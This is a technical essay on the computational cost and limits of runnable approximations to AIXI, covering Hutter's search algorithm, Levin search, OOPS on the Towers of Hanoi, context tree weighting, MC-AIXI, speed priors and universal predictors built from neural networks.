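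The constants follow from how long p has to wait. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of up to L bits, and checking each takes on the order of L² steps. Process A has a tenth of the computer's time, so p joins the list after at most 10·2^(L+1)·O(L²) steps. Process B then computes p's time bound using a fraction 2^-(l(p)+l(t_p)) of another tenth, which takes 10·2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) times as long as the calculation alone. By then C may have just started a long run of a slower program, which it must finish before running p. Since each run is twice as long as the one before, this delay and the next run can together quadruple the waiting time, so the factor of 10 in both expressions becomes 40.

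The factor of 5 comes from C's doubling and its share of the computer. The run in which p finishes lasts at most 2·t_p(x) steps, and the earlier, shorter runs together take at most as many. C gets 80% of the computer's time, so these 4·t_p(x) steps take 5·t_p(x) steps of total time. Giving C a larger share brings the factor closer to 4 but increases both constants.

Nobody needs to know p in advance. In Hutter's example, a user supplies the schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps. If there were a method that provably took only n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would be at most about five times slower than that method on sufficiently large matrices, even if no mathematician ever discovered the method.

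Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved that for certain functions, every program can be replaced by a much faster one, which is usually longer. Hutter's result doesn't contradict this, because his algorithm's speed is guaranteed only relative to programs that have a proof of correctness and of a time bound. For many textbook problems this is a mild restriction, since people who design algorithms usually prove both.

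### What the constants cost

Suppose the proof for p has only 200 bits, about as much as 25 characters of text, and set the constant hidden in O(L²) to 1. Then

$$c_p=40\cdot 2^{201}\cdot 200^2\approx 5\cdot 10^{66}$$

steps. The computer from the AIXItl example, with its 10^18 steps per second, would need about 10^41 years. If p takes n² steps on an input of size n, the term 5n² is larger than c_p only when n exceeds about 10^33. At one item per step, the same computer would take 32 million years just to read an input of that size.

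The other constant, d_p, is smaller but still enormous. If p and the program for its time bound together have 100 bits, d_p is about 5·10^31. Even if the proofs took no time and computing the time bound took only (log₂ n)² steps, the factor 5 would not dominate until n reached about 2·10^17.

The exponential has therefore moved from the factor to the added terms, and it is now larger, because a proof about a program is longer than the program. Suppose that p makes up 60 of the 100 bits. If checking the answer took no time, Levin search would be slower than p by a factor of about 10^18, but it would still be faster than Hutter's algorithm on all inputs smaller than about 2·10^24.

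On any input of realistic size, process A would find no useful proof before the answer was ready. Process C starts with p*, the user's original program, so Hutter's algorithm would run that program at as little as a fifth of its normal speed. If the user had supplied only a formal description, process C would have nothing to run until process A found a useful proof.

Hutter points out that the proofs don't depend on the input, so repeated calls to the algorithm incur c_p only once. This doesn't change much, because for a million items 5n² is 5·10^12 steps, and it would take 10^54 calls to use as much computation as the proof search.

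The small factor also depends on a time bound that is quick to compute. For some programs, including many for the travelling salesman problem, the only known way to find the running time is to run them. Computing the bound then takes as long as running the program, and the total factor becomes 5 + d_p. With the numbers above, this is again about 5·10^31.

Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and describes the paper as a possible warning about order notation, which treats even 10^42 as O(1). His second example is a very simple universal search. It runs the first program on its list in every second step and the next one in every second remaining step, giving the order 1213121412131215. The program in position k takes about 2^k times longer than it would alone. If the list is sorted by length, a 20-bit program comes after roughly a million shorter ones, so its factor is about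 2^1,000,000, compared with 2^20 for Levin search.

The two methods are still equally good in order notation. Levin search is a program on the list, so the simple method runs it too and is slower only by a constant factor. If the code for Levin search is a thousand bits long, its position on the list is around 2^1000, and the constant factor is 2 to the power of 2^1000.

Chedid proposes a simpler variant of Hutter's algorithm and claims a factor of only about L² for a proof of L bits, with no large added term. For a 200-bit proof, the factor would be about 40,000. But the variant doesn't look at L-bit proofs until its time limit reaches 2^L steps, and the calculation assumes that the winning program runs at least as long as the final time limit. With a 200-bit proof, the claim therefore covers only tasks that take more than 10^60 steps. On shorter tasks, the search for the proof still takes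 time exponential in L.

Hutter suggests replacing blind enumeration with a better theorem prover, which could reduce c_p considerably for problems with some mathematical structure. He also mentions special proof formats that a computer can check exponentially faster, and speculates that they could reduce both constants to their logarithms. It is hard to see how faster checking alone could achieve this, because checking contributes only the L² in c_p and the search would still have to go through 2^L candidates.

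### Does this help AIXItl?

The theorem covers only well-defined problems, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified ones it "does not help at all". Someone who can't define what counts as a good translation has no formal specification to give process A.

AIXItl, however, is well defined once someone chooses its three limits, and Hutter shows that his algorithm also works for programs that read and write continuously. One could therefore use AIXItl as the specification p*. The resulting agent would act exactly as AIXItl does and, apart from the added terms, would take about five times as long as the fastest program that provably does the same.

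This removes the factor 2^l only if a much faster program with the same behaviour exists. Such a program would have to find which of about 2^l candidates makes the highest valid claim without running most of them. Hutter's theorem gives no reason to expect this is possible, and Trevisan's observation about search problems suggests that in general it isn't.

### Does a better programming language help?

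Some defenders of AIXItl recommend a better programming language, and the arithmetic supports them. Each bit saved halves the time Levin search takes, so saving 50 bits makes it about 10^15 times faster. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber explain that hardly anyone uses Levin search because the fastest program for a real problem is unlikely to have fewer than 50 bits in a general-purpose language.

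They recommend a language with short codes for powerful instructions from the problem's field. Their test case was logical satisfiability, the task of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. They took two existing programs, one of which finds solutions quickly when there are any but never stops when there are none. Its speed also varies greatly with its random starting point. The other program handles both cases but is much slower.

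Schaul and Schmidhuber's language has one code for the slow program and a series of codes for the fast one, each with a different random starting point. A third of the time goes to the slow program, a third to the fast one's first starting point, and a third to all the others. This combination was a robust way to use both programs on 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable. By construction, it takes at most three times as long as the better of the two.

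This language reduces the factor from 10^15 to 3, but it can express only two programs for satisfiability. Schaul and Schmidhuber call the trade-off between generality and slowdown unresolvable, since reducing the slowdown requires a more biased language.

One can keep universality in a formal sense by including a complete general-purpose language as a fallback. If the codes for specialised programs begin with 0 and those for general programs begin with 1, each general program becomes one bit longer, which doubles the time needed to find it. This extra overhead is small, but it comes on top of the original factor of 2^l, which remains for any problem the designer did not foresee.

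No choice of language can avoid this, because short codes are scarce. There are only about a million 20-bit codes, so giving one to another program means taking it from a program that already has one. Whoever chooses the language has to know which programs should get the short codes. In the satisfiability example, Schaul and Schmidhuber knew two good programs and knew that their weaknesses were complementary.

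A computer can learn part of this knowledge. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) adapts Levin search to puzzles by replacing program length with a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The search is faster when the policy assigns a higher probability to a sequence of actions that solves the puzzle.

Program search can also succeed where short solutions exist. *The program is still there* (2026) reports on a system that found verified programs for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). The system failed when the program it found was no shorter than the data, when a short program existed but the search did not cover it, or when time ran out before it found a long program. In these tasks, a program's output is easy to compare with the known data.

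### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin search starts from scratch on every new problem. Solomonoff proposed in the 1980s that a machine should build new solutions out of old ones. This shortens the programs it has to look for, because a reference to a stored solution can be much shorter than the solution's code.

Jürgen Schmidhuber developed this idea into a complete method, the *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS; Schmidhuber, 2004), which works through a series of tasks and permanently stores the programs that succeed. On a new task, OOPS spends half its time testing extensions of the most recent successful program and half testing new programs, which can call stored programs or copy and edit them.

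If the aim is a single program for the whole series, fresh programs have to solve all the earlier tasks again. Extensions of the stored program don't need to be retested on those tasks, because a program reads added instructions only after reaching the end of its own, and the stored program finished the earlier tasks before that point.

OOPS allocates time by probability instead of length. Each instruction has a probability, and a program's share of the time is the product of its instructions' probabilities. A program can also change these probabilities for its own continuation, so that part of the program directs the search for the rest. Dividing the time between extensions and fresh programs slows the search by at most a factor of 2, doubling the time limits adds another factor of 2, and undoing the effects of failed programs adds at most one more. In total, OOPS is at most about 8 times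 slower than an ideal search with the same initial probabilities, though those probabilities can still be very unfavourable.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, and there is no reward before the end. But a short program that calls itself can generate the solution for any number of disks.

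OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks within a week on an ordinary computer of the time. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing k ones followed by k twos. It solved this for k up to 5 with increasingly long and clumsy extensions of its first program. For k = 6, it was faster to find a new program, a short one that called itself and solved the task for every k. This training took about 0.3 days.

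OOPS then started on the Towers of Hanoi and found a general solution after roughly three days in total. It solved all 60 tasks, 30 of each kind, in about four days, trying some 94 billion programs and program prefixes. Running the solution on 30 disks took 33 billion steps, or 5% of the total time.

The successful program had ten instructions. The last seven solved the puzzle, and the first three raised the probabilities of the five instructions from the earlier solution. Those three instructions made the program longer but much more probable. Counting a program with probability 2^(-l) as l bits long gives a measure of how much this helped the search.

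| Starting point | Probability of the solution | Equivalent length |
|---|---|---|
| 73 instructions, no training | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 44 bits |
| 73 instructions, after training | 9.3 × 10^-11 | 33 bits |
| Only the 7 instructions needed | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 20 bits |

Schmidhuber estimates that the training made the search about a thousand times faster and that OOPS would otherwise have needed several years. But besides training OOPS, he had given it instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of the pegs, told it the number of disks, and raised the probabilities of several instructions he expected to be useful. He also chose a training task whose solution calls itself, as the solution to the Towers of Hanoi does.

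Schmidhuber calculated the last row of the table. With hindsight, one could remove every instruction except the seven that the solution uses. The search would then solve the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training, but the language would no longer be universal. In this example, giving up universality would have saved 24 bits, while learning from an easier task saved 11.

Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that, for tasks with a reliable check, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data and the solution share. Training can therefore make the search up to 2^30 (about a billion) times faster if they share 30 bits, but it doesn't help if they share none.

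The logarithm of the speed-up also can't exceed K, the complexity of the source that produces the tasks. Achille and Soatto point out that, as a consequence, there would be nothing to learn from earlier tasks if the data came from Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture has a very short description, so a universal learner already has all the advance knowledge that such a world permits. Experience speeds up the search only when the world has particular regularities that the learner did not know about.

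Most pairs of possible problems have nothing in common, but Schmidhuber argues that the problems people care about tend to be closely related, especially when a teacher has put them in order. OOPS depends on that order. It doesn't generate easier tasks itself, and solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone.

The remaining exponential factor limits how far apart two successive tasks can be. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might find 200 additional bits of program within a minute if the program takes 10^20 steps to run. He expects searches for 300 additional bits to fail for centuries to come.

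OOPS also has to undo everything a failed program has done before it tries the next one. This is easy in a simulation, but may be impossible for a real robot that has knocked something over. Schmidhuber writes that when the environment can't be reset, OOPS loses its theoretical foundation and becomes a heuristic. For reinforcement learning, he sketches a system with two copies of OOPS. One searches for a program that predicts the environment, and the other uses that program's predictions to search for a good plan, so failed plans do no damage outside the computer. He leaves open whether this is provably a nearly optimal way to use limited computing time.

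## What do the versions that can be run give up?

Levin search and OOPS keep every program available and are designed to reach the useful ones sooner. A learner can also save time by averaging over fewer hypotheses than AIXI does, or by giving less weight to slow ones, but both methods give up some universality.

For any predictor that can be run, one can write a program whose output the predictor never learns, however much data it gets. The program runs a copy of the predictor at every step and prints whichever bit has the lower predicted probability. Universal induction would learn this output, because the program is only slightly longer than the predictor's own code. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use this argument to show that no predictor in a certain class of computing time can learn every source in that class.

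Such a source is artificial, so failing on it may not matter much in practice. The ordinary regularities a faster method misses matter more, and so does the extra data it needs to learn the others.

### How to average over 458,330 models at once

Averaging over many hypotheses is slow if the computer has to run each one separately, as AIXItl does, but it can be fast if the hypotheses share parts. The best-known example of the fast kind is context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995.

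Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the most recent bits matter for the next one. One tree might use a single probability after a 1, but after a 0 also use the bit before it. This tree has three contexts (1, 00 and 10), each with its own unknown probability that the next bit is a 1. The method's depth D is the largest number of earlier bits a tree may use.

Within a context, the method treats the bits like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After a zeros and b ones, it estimates the probability of another 1 as

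$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

The estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 after a single 0. Multiplying the successive estimates gives P_coin, the probability of all the bits seen so far in that context.

The method doesn't know which tree is right, so it stores counts for every context of up to D bits and combines them with a recursive formula. For a context n, let 0n and 1n be the two longer contexts that include one more earlier bit. Then

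$$P(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{coin}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P(0n)\cdot P(1n)$$

Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that no earlier bits matter, and half to the hypothesis that at least one does. Contexts of the full length D can't split further, so for them P equals P_coin. At the root, where the context is empty, P is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over all trees. Trees with more splits automatically get less weight, much as longer programs do in Solomonoff's mixture.

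The sequence 1001, an example from *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009), shows how updates work at depth 2. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit, 0, follows 10, so it changes the counts for the contexts 10, 0 and the root. The fourth bit, 1, follows 00, so it changes the counts for 00, 0 and the root.

| Context | Bits seen there | P_coin | P |
|---|---|---|---|
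| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/16 |
| Root | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ × 1/8 + ½ × (3/16 × 1) = 5/32 |

The factor of 1 in the last row belongs to the context 1, which has no data yet. The root's value was 1/2 before the fourth bit arrived, so the method had assigned a 1 the probability 5/32 ÷ 1/2, or 31%. Trees that distinguish 00 from 10 had assigned a 1 50% and the others 25%, so the combined weight of the trees that distinguish them rises from 25% to 40%.

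The calculation covered all five trees of depth 2 or less without listing them. This works because multiplying two sums produces every combination of their terms. At depth 5, each side of the root has 677 possible subtrees, which makes 677² combinations, plus the tree that doesn't split at all, for a total of 458,330 trees. But each new bit changes only six nodes, from the root to a context of five bits. At depth 96, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits, but each new bit changes only 97 nodes.

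If a tree of this kind with fixed probabilities generates the data, the total expected squared error of context tree weighting grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bits. For a source with four contexts of two bits each, the bound is about 33 after a million bits. Solomonoff's bound would eventually stop growing if a program can compute the four probabilities exactly, whereas context tree weighting has to keep refining its estimates.

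To save computing time, the versions that can be run consider only short-memory patterns. A short program can print the binary digits of π, but a context tree predicts them no better than coin tosses. Even some short-memory patterns take a very long time to learn. Suppose that each observation consists of 20 random bits, and the reward is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A program of perhaps a few hundred bits expresses this rule, so universal induction would make at most a few hundred mistakes. A context tree needs a separate context for each of the roughly one million possible observations and has to encounter every one at least once, so it needs at least about a million cycles to learn the rule.

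### An agent built from context trees

Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent, MC-AIXI, replaces both parts of Hutter's formula, using context trees instead of the mixture over all programs and random sampling instead of the exhaustive search through possible futures.

The agent has one context tree for each bit of the observation and reward. Its own actions count as context, but it doesn't try to predict them. To choose an action, it runs several hundred simulations or more. Each one goes through these steps:

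1. Start from the current history and choose an action.
2. Draw an observation and a reward at random, using the probabilities from the context trees.
3. Repeat this until the simulation reaches a situation that no earlier one has reached, and add that situation to the search tree.
4. Choose random actions for the rest of the horizon.
5. Add up the rewards and update the average for every action along the path.

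In situations that earlier simulations have already visited, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T is the number of earlier visits, T_a is how often the simulations have tried this action and C is a constant. If C is 1, an action with an average of 0.5 after four tries has priority over one with an average of 0.6 after a hundred, because the agent knows much less about it. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search with the same model would give.

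The largest test was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with 4 actions and 24 bits for each observation-reward pair. An exhaustive search four cycles ahead might have to examine up to 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31. The agent instead ran 500 simulations, which takes roughly five million updates of context-tree nodes.

Veness and colleagues also tested the agent on eight smaller problems. It received only bits, without the rules, and had to learn what its actions did. The table lists the experience and search time it needed to play nearly optimally on an eight-core workstation.

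| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Two doors, one hiding a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| The same, but the agent must first stand up | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid without visible landmarks | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
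| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The agent did at least as well as two rival general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they could be compared. But it needed a lot of training for such small problems. Kuhn poker uses only a king, a queen and a jack, and the agent needed five million cycles to play it well, probably because the best possible average is only 1/18 of a chip per round, which is hard to distinguish from luck. A faster computer would not have reduced the number of cycles.

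Most of the problems hardly tested the planning. A simpler planner, which compared only the possible next actions and then simulated random play, scored almost the same on six of the eight. The clearest exception was the tiger problem in which the agent has to stand up first, where the simpler planner's average reward was −0.97 instead of 3.97.

In Pac-Man, the agent could not see the maze and received only hints about nearby walls, food and ghosts. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, and it improved with both experience and search time. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

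Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this agent to handle real images or sound. Modelling such data would require very large trees, and learning them would require a prohibitive amount of experience. Running more simulations would not help, because the simulated futures would come from the same inadequate model.

AIXI experiments exactly when the knowledge is worth the reward given up. The agent also lost this ability, because its horizon was between 2 and 12 cycles, too short for most experiments to make up for the lost reward. It therefore had to take random actions during training. In the Pac-Man game, almost every action was random at first, and 37% still were after 100,000 cycles. The designers chose the horizon, the depth of the trees and the rate of random actions separately for each problem, which gave the agent some knowledge of the domain.

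If a context tree of the permitted depth can describe the environment, the agent's estimates of future reward converge to the true values for any fixed way of acting. Its average reward should also approach the best possible if no mistake is permanent, though Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this isn't completely rigorous. They also assume that the agent plans for the rest of its life, which the agent in the experiments did not do.

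### Giving less weight to slow programs

Context trees save time by excluding almost all programs. Another approach keeps them all but penalizes running time. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's mixture gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative, the Speed Prior, is based on the phases of Levin search, in which a short program gets more steps than a long one. It gives a higher probability to data that appear in an early phase.

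For a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the data, the weight is roughly 2^(-2l)/t. Filan and colleagues also study a variant with the weight 2^(-l)/t, which is Solomonoff's weight divided by the running time. Suppose a 10-bit program needs a million steps to print the data and a 20-bit program needs a hundred. The 10-bit program then gets about 100 times the weight of the 20-bit program under the first formula, but about a tenth of its weight under the second.

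| Method | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's mixture | 1,024 to 1 for the short program |
| Schmidhuber's Speed Prior | 105 to 1 for the short program |
| Filan and colleagues' variant | 10 to 1 for the fast program |

Under both speed priors, slow hypotheses gradually lose influence. In the variant, all data that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

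This reduces accuracy only slightly as long as the true source is reasonably fast. Suppose a 1,000-bit deterministic program takes n² steps to print n bits. Over a million bits, dividing its weight by n² has the same effect as making the program 40 bits longer. The variant can therefore give the wrong bit the higher probability at most 1,040 times, compared with 1,000 for Solomonoff's mixture. The number of errors on a deterministic source grows in proportion to log n if the running time grows as a power of n. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy sources, but only for their own variant. The question remained open for Schmidhuber's original version.

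Both versions are computable, but the known algorithm for Schmidhuber's takes time exponential in the amount of data, and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time. For n bits of data, the bound for Schmidhuber's version grows roughly as 4^n, so a sequence of only 100 bits could take about 10^60 steps. Better algorithms may exist, but none can compute either version in polynomial time. If one could, a source that used it to always print the less likely bit would also be fast, and the speed prior would have to predict that source well, even though the source was built to make its predictions fail.

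Schmidhuber's version is faster on data that a fast program generates. The time then grows only as a power of n, but the calculation behind this result contains a factor of 2^(2l), where l is again the length of the program. For a 30-bit program, this factor is about 10^18. The Speed Prior makes universal prediction computable, but its overhead is still exponential in program length.

### Are Katayama's variants any cheaper?

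Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes the limits on program length and running time. His agent, UCAI, avoids infinite loops by describing environments in a programming language whose programs always finish. Such languages can imitate a Turing machine with any given time limit and can also express programs that no single time limit would cover. They still can't express every computable environment, so UCAI is not fully universal either.

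The agent has to average over infinitely many programs, so Katayama has it calculate each expected reward digit by digit. Each digit is final once computed, and the agent needs only enough digits to see which action is better. The calculation would never end if two actions were exactly equal in value. Katayama therefore adds random low-order digits to the programs' prior weights, which makes an exact tie practically impossible, so the agent decides in finite time with probability 1.

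"More powerful" here means the agent can represent more environments. The comparison suits Hutter's simpler time-limited agent better than AIXItl, because AIXItl's limits apply to the programs that choose actions, not to the environments.

Nothing in UCAI's construction reduces the computation it needs. Its formula keeps the full alternation of maxima and sums, so planning still takes time exponential in the horizon. The agent also has to go through programs until the rest have too little weight to change its choice. After a long history, the programs that still fit the history have very little weight themselves, so in an ordinary programming language the agent would have to examine exponentially many. AIXItl has a known limit on its time per cycle, but UCAI's time depends on how close in value the best two actions are.

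### Training a network on random programs

A neural network can do much of the computation in advance, during training. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. A network with the lowest possible average error on such data would make the same predictions as a mixture over the programs, without running any of them.

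Grau-Moya and colleagues used a programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Choosing instructions completely at random yields mostly dull programs, so they changed the probabilities, which produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the change doesn't affect universality in theory, as long as every program remains possible.

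They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, including Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence while updating an internal memory. Larger networks generally did better. The main results were:

- On data from random context trees, the largest Transformer matched context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for such data. The largest LSTM came close.
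- When they trained the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks at once, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the largest Transformer was clearly the best.
- On the output of random programs, all the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that had produced each sequence. This benchmark is loose, but the networks had no access to the programs.
- Transformers trained only on random programs did slightly better on the algorithmic tasks than they would have by guessing.
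- When the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of the 256 used in training, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

The match with context tree weighting is impressive because nobody gave the network the recursive formula. But failure on longer sequences is a serious weakness in a universal predictor, since Solomonoff's bound covers sequences of any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they can't guarantee their networks are universal.

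Each network was trained on 64 million sequences, or about 2^26. If the programs behind them were generated by fair coin tosses, a particular 26-bit program would turn up about once, and a particular 40-bit program would almost certainly never appear. The approach can work only because networks can generalise to programs they have not encountered, but the training data alone don't ensure that they will.

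### How much does a small error in training matter?

A real network only approximates the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens to Solomonoff's bound if the network's total prediction loss, averaged over sequences from the mixture, is at most η bits above the minimum. For a source of complexity K, the bound on total squared error changes from order K to order

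$$K+\eta\cdot 2^K$$

The table uses their constants with η = 0.001, and assumes that the source's weight in the mixture is exactly 2^(-K).

| Complexity of the source | Exact mixture | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 12 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 1,172 |
| 30 bits | 21 | 1.2 million |

These are worst cases, but Li and Teng show that the exponential term is unavoidable. For example, a predictor could be changed so that, after an opening string with probability 2^(-30) under the mixture, it gives both bits a probability of one half for the next million steps. This raises the average loss by at most 0.001 bits because the string is so rare. But in an environment that always begins with that string, the predictor does no better than chance for a million steps.

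The average case is much better. If sources occur as often in use as they did in training, the extra error is of order η. In the intermediate case, where no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, Li and Teng give a bound of order log C + C·η. They suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks, and that adding examples of important but rare tasks to the training data should help.

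The worst-case theorem implies that if η is finite, the total error is finite for every computable source. But any predictor that runs on a computer makes endless errors on the source that always prints the bit the predictor gives the lower probability. For sequences of unlimited length, η measured against Solomonoff's full mixture must therefore be infinite for every predictor that can run. The theorem can still apply to sequences of limited length, or to a mixture with limits on program length and running time, like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used for training.

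### The methods compared

| Method | Hypotheses | Cost per step | Surviving guarantee | Largest task shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | Patterns that depend on the last D bits | D + 1 node updates per bit | Total error grows as log n if the source is in the class | Supplied the predictions in the Pac-Man game |
| MC-AIXI | The same, with actions as context | Hundreds to thousands of simulations per cycle | Estimated values converge for a fixed way of acting, if the environment is in the class | Pac-Man with a hidden maze |
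| Speed Prior | All programs, with less weight for slow ones | Exponential in the length of the data | Errors grow as log n on fast sources without noise | None |
| UCAI | All programs in a language where every program finishes | Finite, but with no fixed limit | A decision in finite time with probability 1 | None |
| Networks trained on random programs | Whatever the network has learned | One pass through the network per symbol | A small extra error on average, if training comes close to the optimum | 15 algorithmic tasks, with sequences of 256 symbols |

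## How much can an agent learn from reward alone?

With unlimited, instant computation, an agent could run AIXI itself, but it would still have to wait for the environment to respond in every cycle. The number of cycles it needed would depend on how much it could learn from each response about which actions earn reward.

### A 20-bit password

Suppose an agent is trying to open a lock whose owner chose a 20-bit password by tossing a coin 20 times. In each cycle the agent enters one of the 1,048,576 possible passwords and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A failed attempt rules out one password and reveals nothing about the others, so the agent can only try them one at a time. This takes about 524,288 attempts on average, whatever order it chooses.

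Now suppose the reward is the number of correct bits. The agent enters 20 zeros, notes the score and then changes the first bit to a 1. The first bit is a 1 if the score rises and a 0 if it falls. After testing 19 bits this way, the agent can work out the last one from the first score, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt. If the lock showed which bits were correct, the agent would need at most two attempts.

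AIXI has no advantage, on average, on the lock that rewards only the full password when all passwords are equally likely. Its mixture gives more weight to passwords with short descriptions, such as 20 zeros, so AIXI would try those early. That helps if the owner has picked a simple password.

More computing power speeds up the search only if the agent can check passwords itself. If it has a copy of the lock's checking program, which takes a thousand steps per password, a computer running 10^18 steps per second could test the whole list in about a nanosecond. If the agent has to use the lock, which accepts one attempt every ten seconds, the search takes 61 days on average, however fast the computer is.

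### Hutter's error bounds

Hutter uses almost the same example, which he calls OnlyOne, to show a limit on what theorems about AIXI can guarantee. Exactly one of the agent's N possible actions earns a reward, and that action has no short description. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, there is an environment in which the rewarded action comes last. The complexity K of such an environment is about log₂ N, so an agent can make about 2^K errors in the worst case.

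An error bound that depends only on K and holds for all environments can't be lower than about 2^K, or about 10^30 errors when K = 100. Universal induction, by contrast, makes a number of errors roughly proportional to K. Hutter does not count the 2^K bound against AIXI, because no unbiased agent could do better. But he calls it vacuous, since the interesting part of an agent's life is much shorter than 2^K cycles.

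Hutter also considers the case where AIXI only has to predict the next bit of a sequence. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, with no other observation. The reward contains as much information as the bit itself, because a wrong guess between two possible answers reveals the right one. Even so, the best bound he could prove is again of order 2^K, where K is now the complexity of the sequence. The proof covers sequences without noise and an agent that looks only one cycle ahead.

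AIXI compares the total weight of the programs that would reward a 0 with that of the programs that would reward a 1, and it guesses the bit with the greater weight. The correct program has a weight of about 2^(-K) and is always among those that would reward the right bit. So if AIXI guesses wrong, the programs that predicted a reward for its guess must together weigh at least as much as the correct program, and the missing reward eliminates all of them. Since the total weight is at most 1, AIXI can guess wrong at most about 2^K times.

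In universal induction, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, because every program predicts either a 0 or a 1. AIXI's mixture also contains environments that reward neither answer in the next cycle. These environments survive an error, so if they hold most of the weight, the error eliminates only a tiny fraction of the total.

Hutter thinks the bound is far too pessimistic in this case. He has a "strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that the true number of errors grows in proportion to K. His arguments are that the formula for AIXI's guess closely resembles the one for universal induction, and that he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more errors than he conjectures. For a sequence with a complexity of 1,000 bits, his conjecture gives a bound on the order of 1,000 errors, while the existing bound is on the order of 10^301. Hutter writes that AIXI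 would not be sufficient for realistic applications if the higher figure were correct.

The conjecture seems plausible. If all environments that react to the agent's actions are removed from the mixture, AIXI becomes the ordinary universal predictor, and the low bound applies. The missing step is a proof that AIXI quickly learns for itself that its guesses don't influence the sequence. Learning this could not help in the OnlyOne example, because a wrong answer there leaves almost all the other answers possible.

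Unlike a predictor's mistake, an agent's poor choice may give it no useful data. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) reports that in some settings it is impossible to prove that AIXI's behaviour converges to optimal behaviour as fast as Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities. In other settings the question remains open.

Convergence to optimal behaviour is much easier without a time limit. On the 20-bit lock, any agent that tries each password once will behave optimally after at most about a million cycles. On a 100-bit lock, this can take about 10^30 cycles. Hutter calls a problem asymptotically learnable if the share of wrong decisions approaches zero. Both locks meet this definition, but he concedes that theorems about asymptotic learnability are often too weak to be useful in practice.

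He also describes how a bound of order 2^K can become useful. Later in the agent's life, the bound depends on the complexity that remains given the agent's history so far. For example, the agent may observe a note that earns no reward but contains the first 17 bits of the password. Only three bits are then missing, so eight attempts are enough.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

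Hutter applies this idea to teaching. The agent has to learn a relation R, a set of questions paired with their correct answers. The questions might be pictures of objects and the answers their names. In every cycle the agent gives an answer and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct.

One way to teach R is to show the agent complete question-answer pairs and occasionally a question without its answer. AIXI predicts its observations as well as its rewards, so it favours short programs that reproduce the examples. After enough examples, those programs must contain R in some form, even without rewards. The agent still needs rewards to learn that it should answer the open questions according to R. A program that models this can reuse the copy of R it already contains, so the additional code is short and its length doesn't depend on R. The rewards therefore have to supply only a constant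 number of bits.

The other way is to show the agent only questions. Containing R doesn't help a program when no answers appear in the data, so the rewards have to supply all the information about R. This is about K(R) bits, where K(R) is the complexity of the relation.

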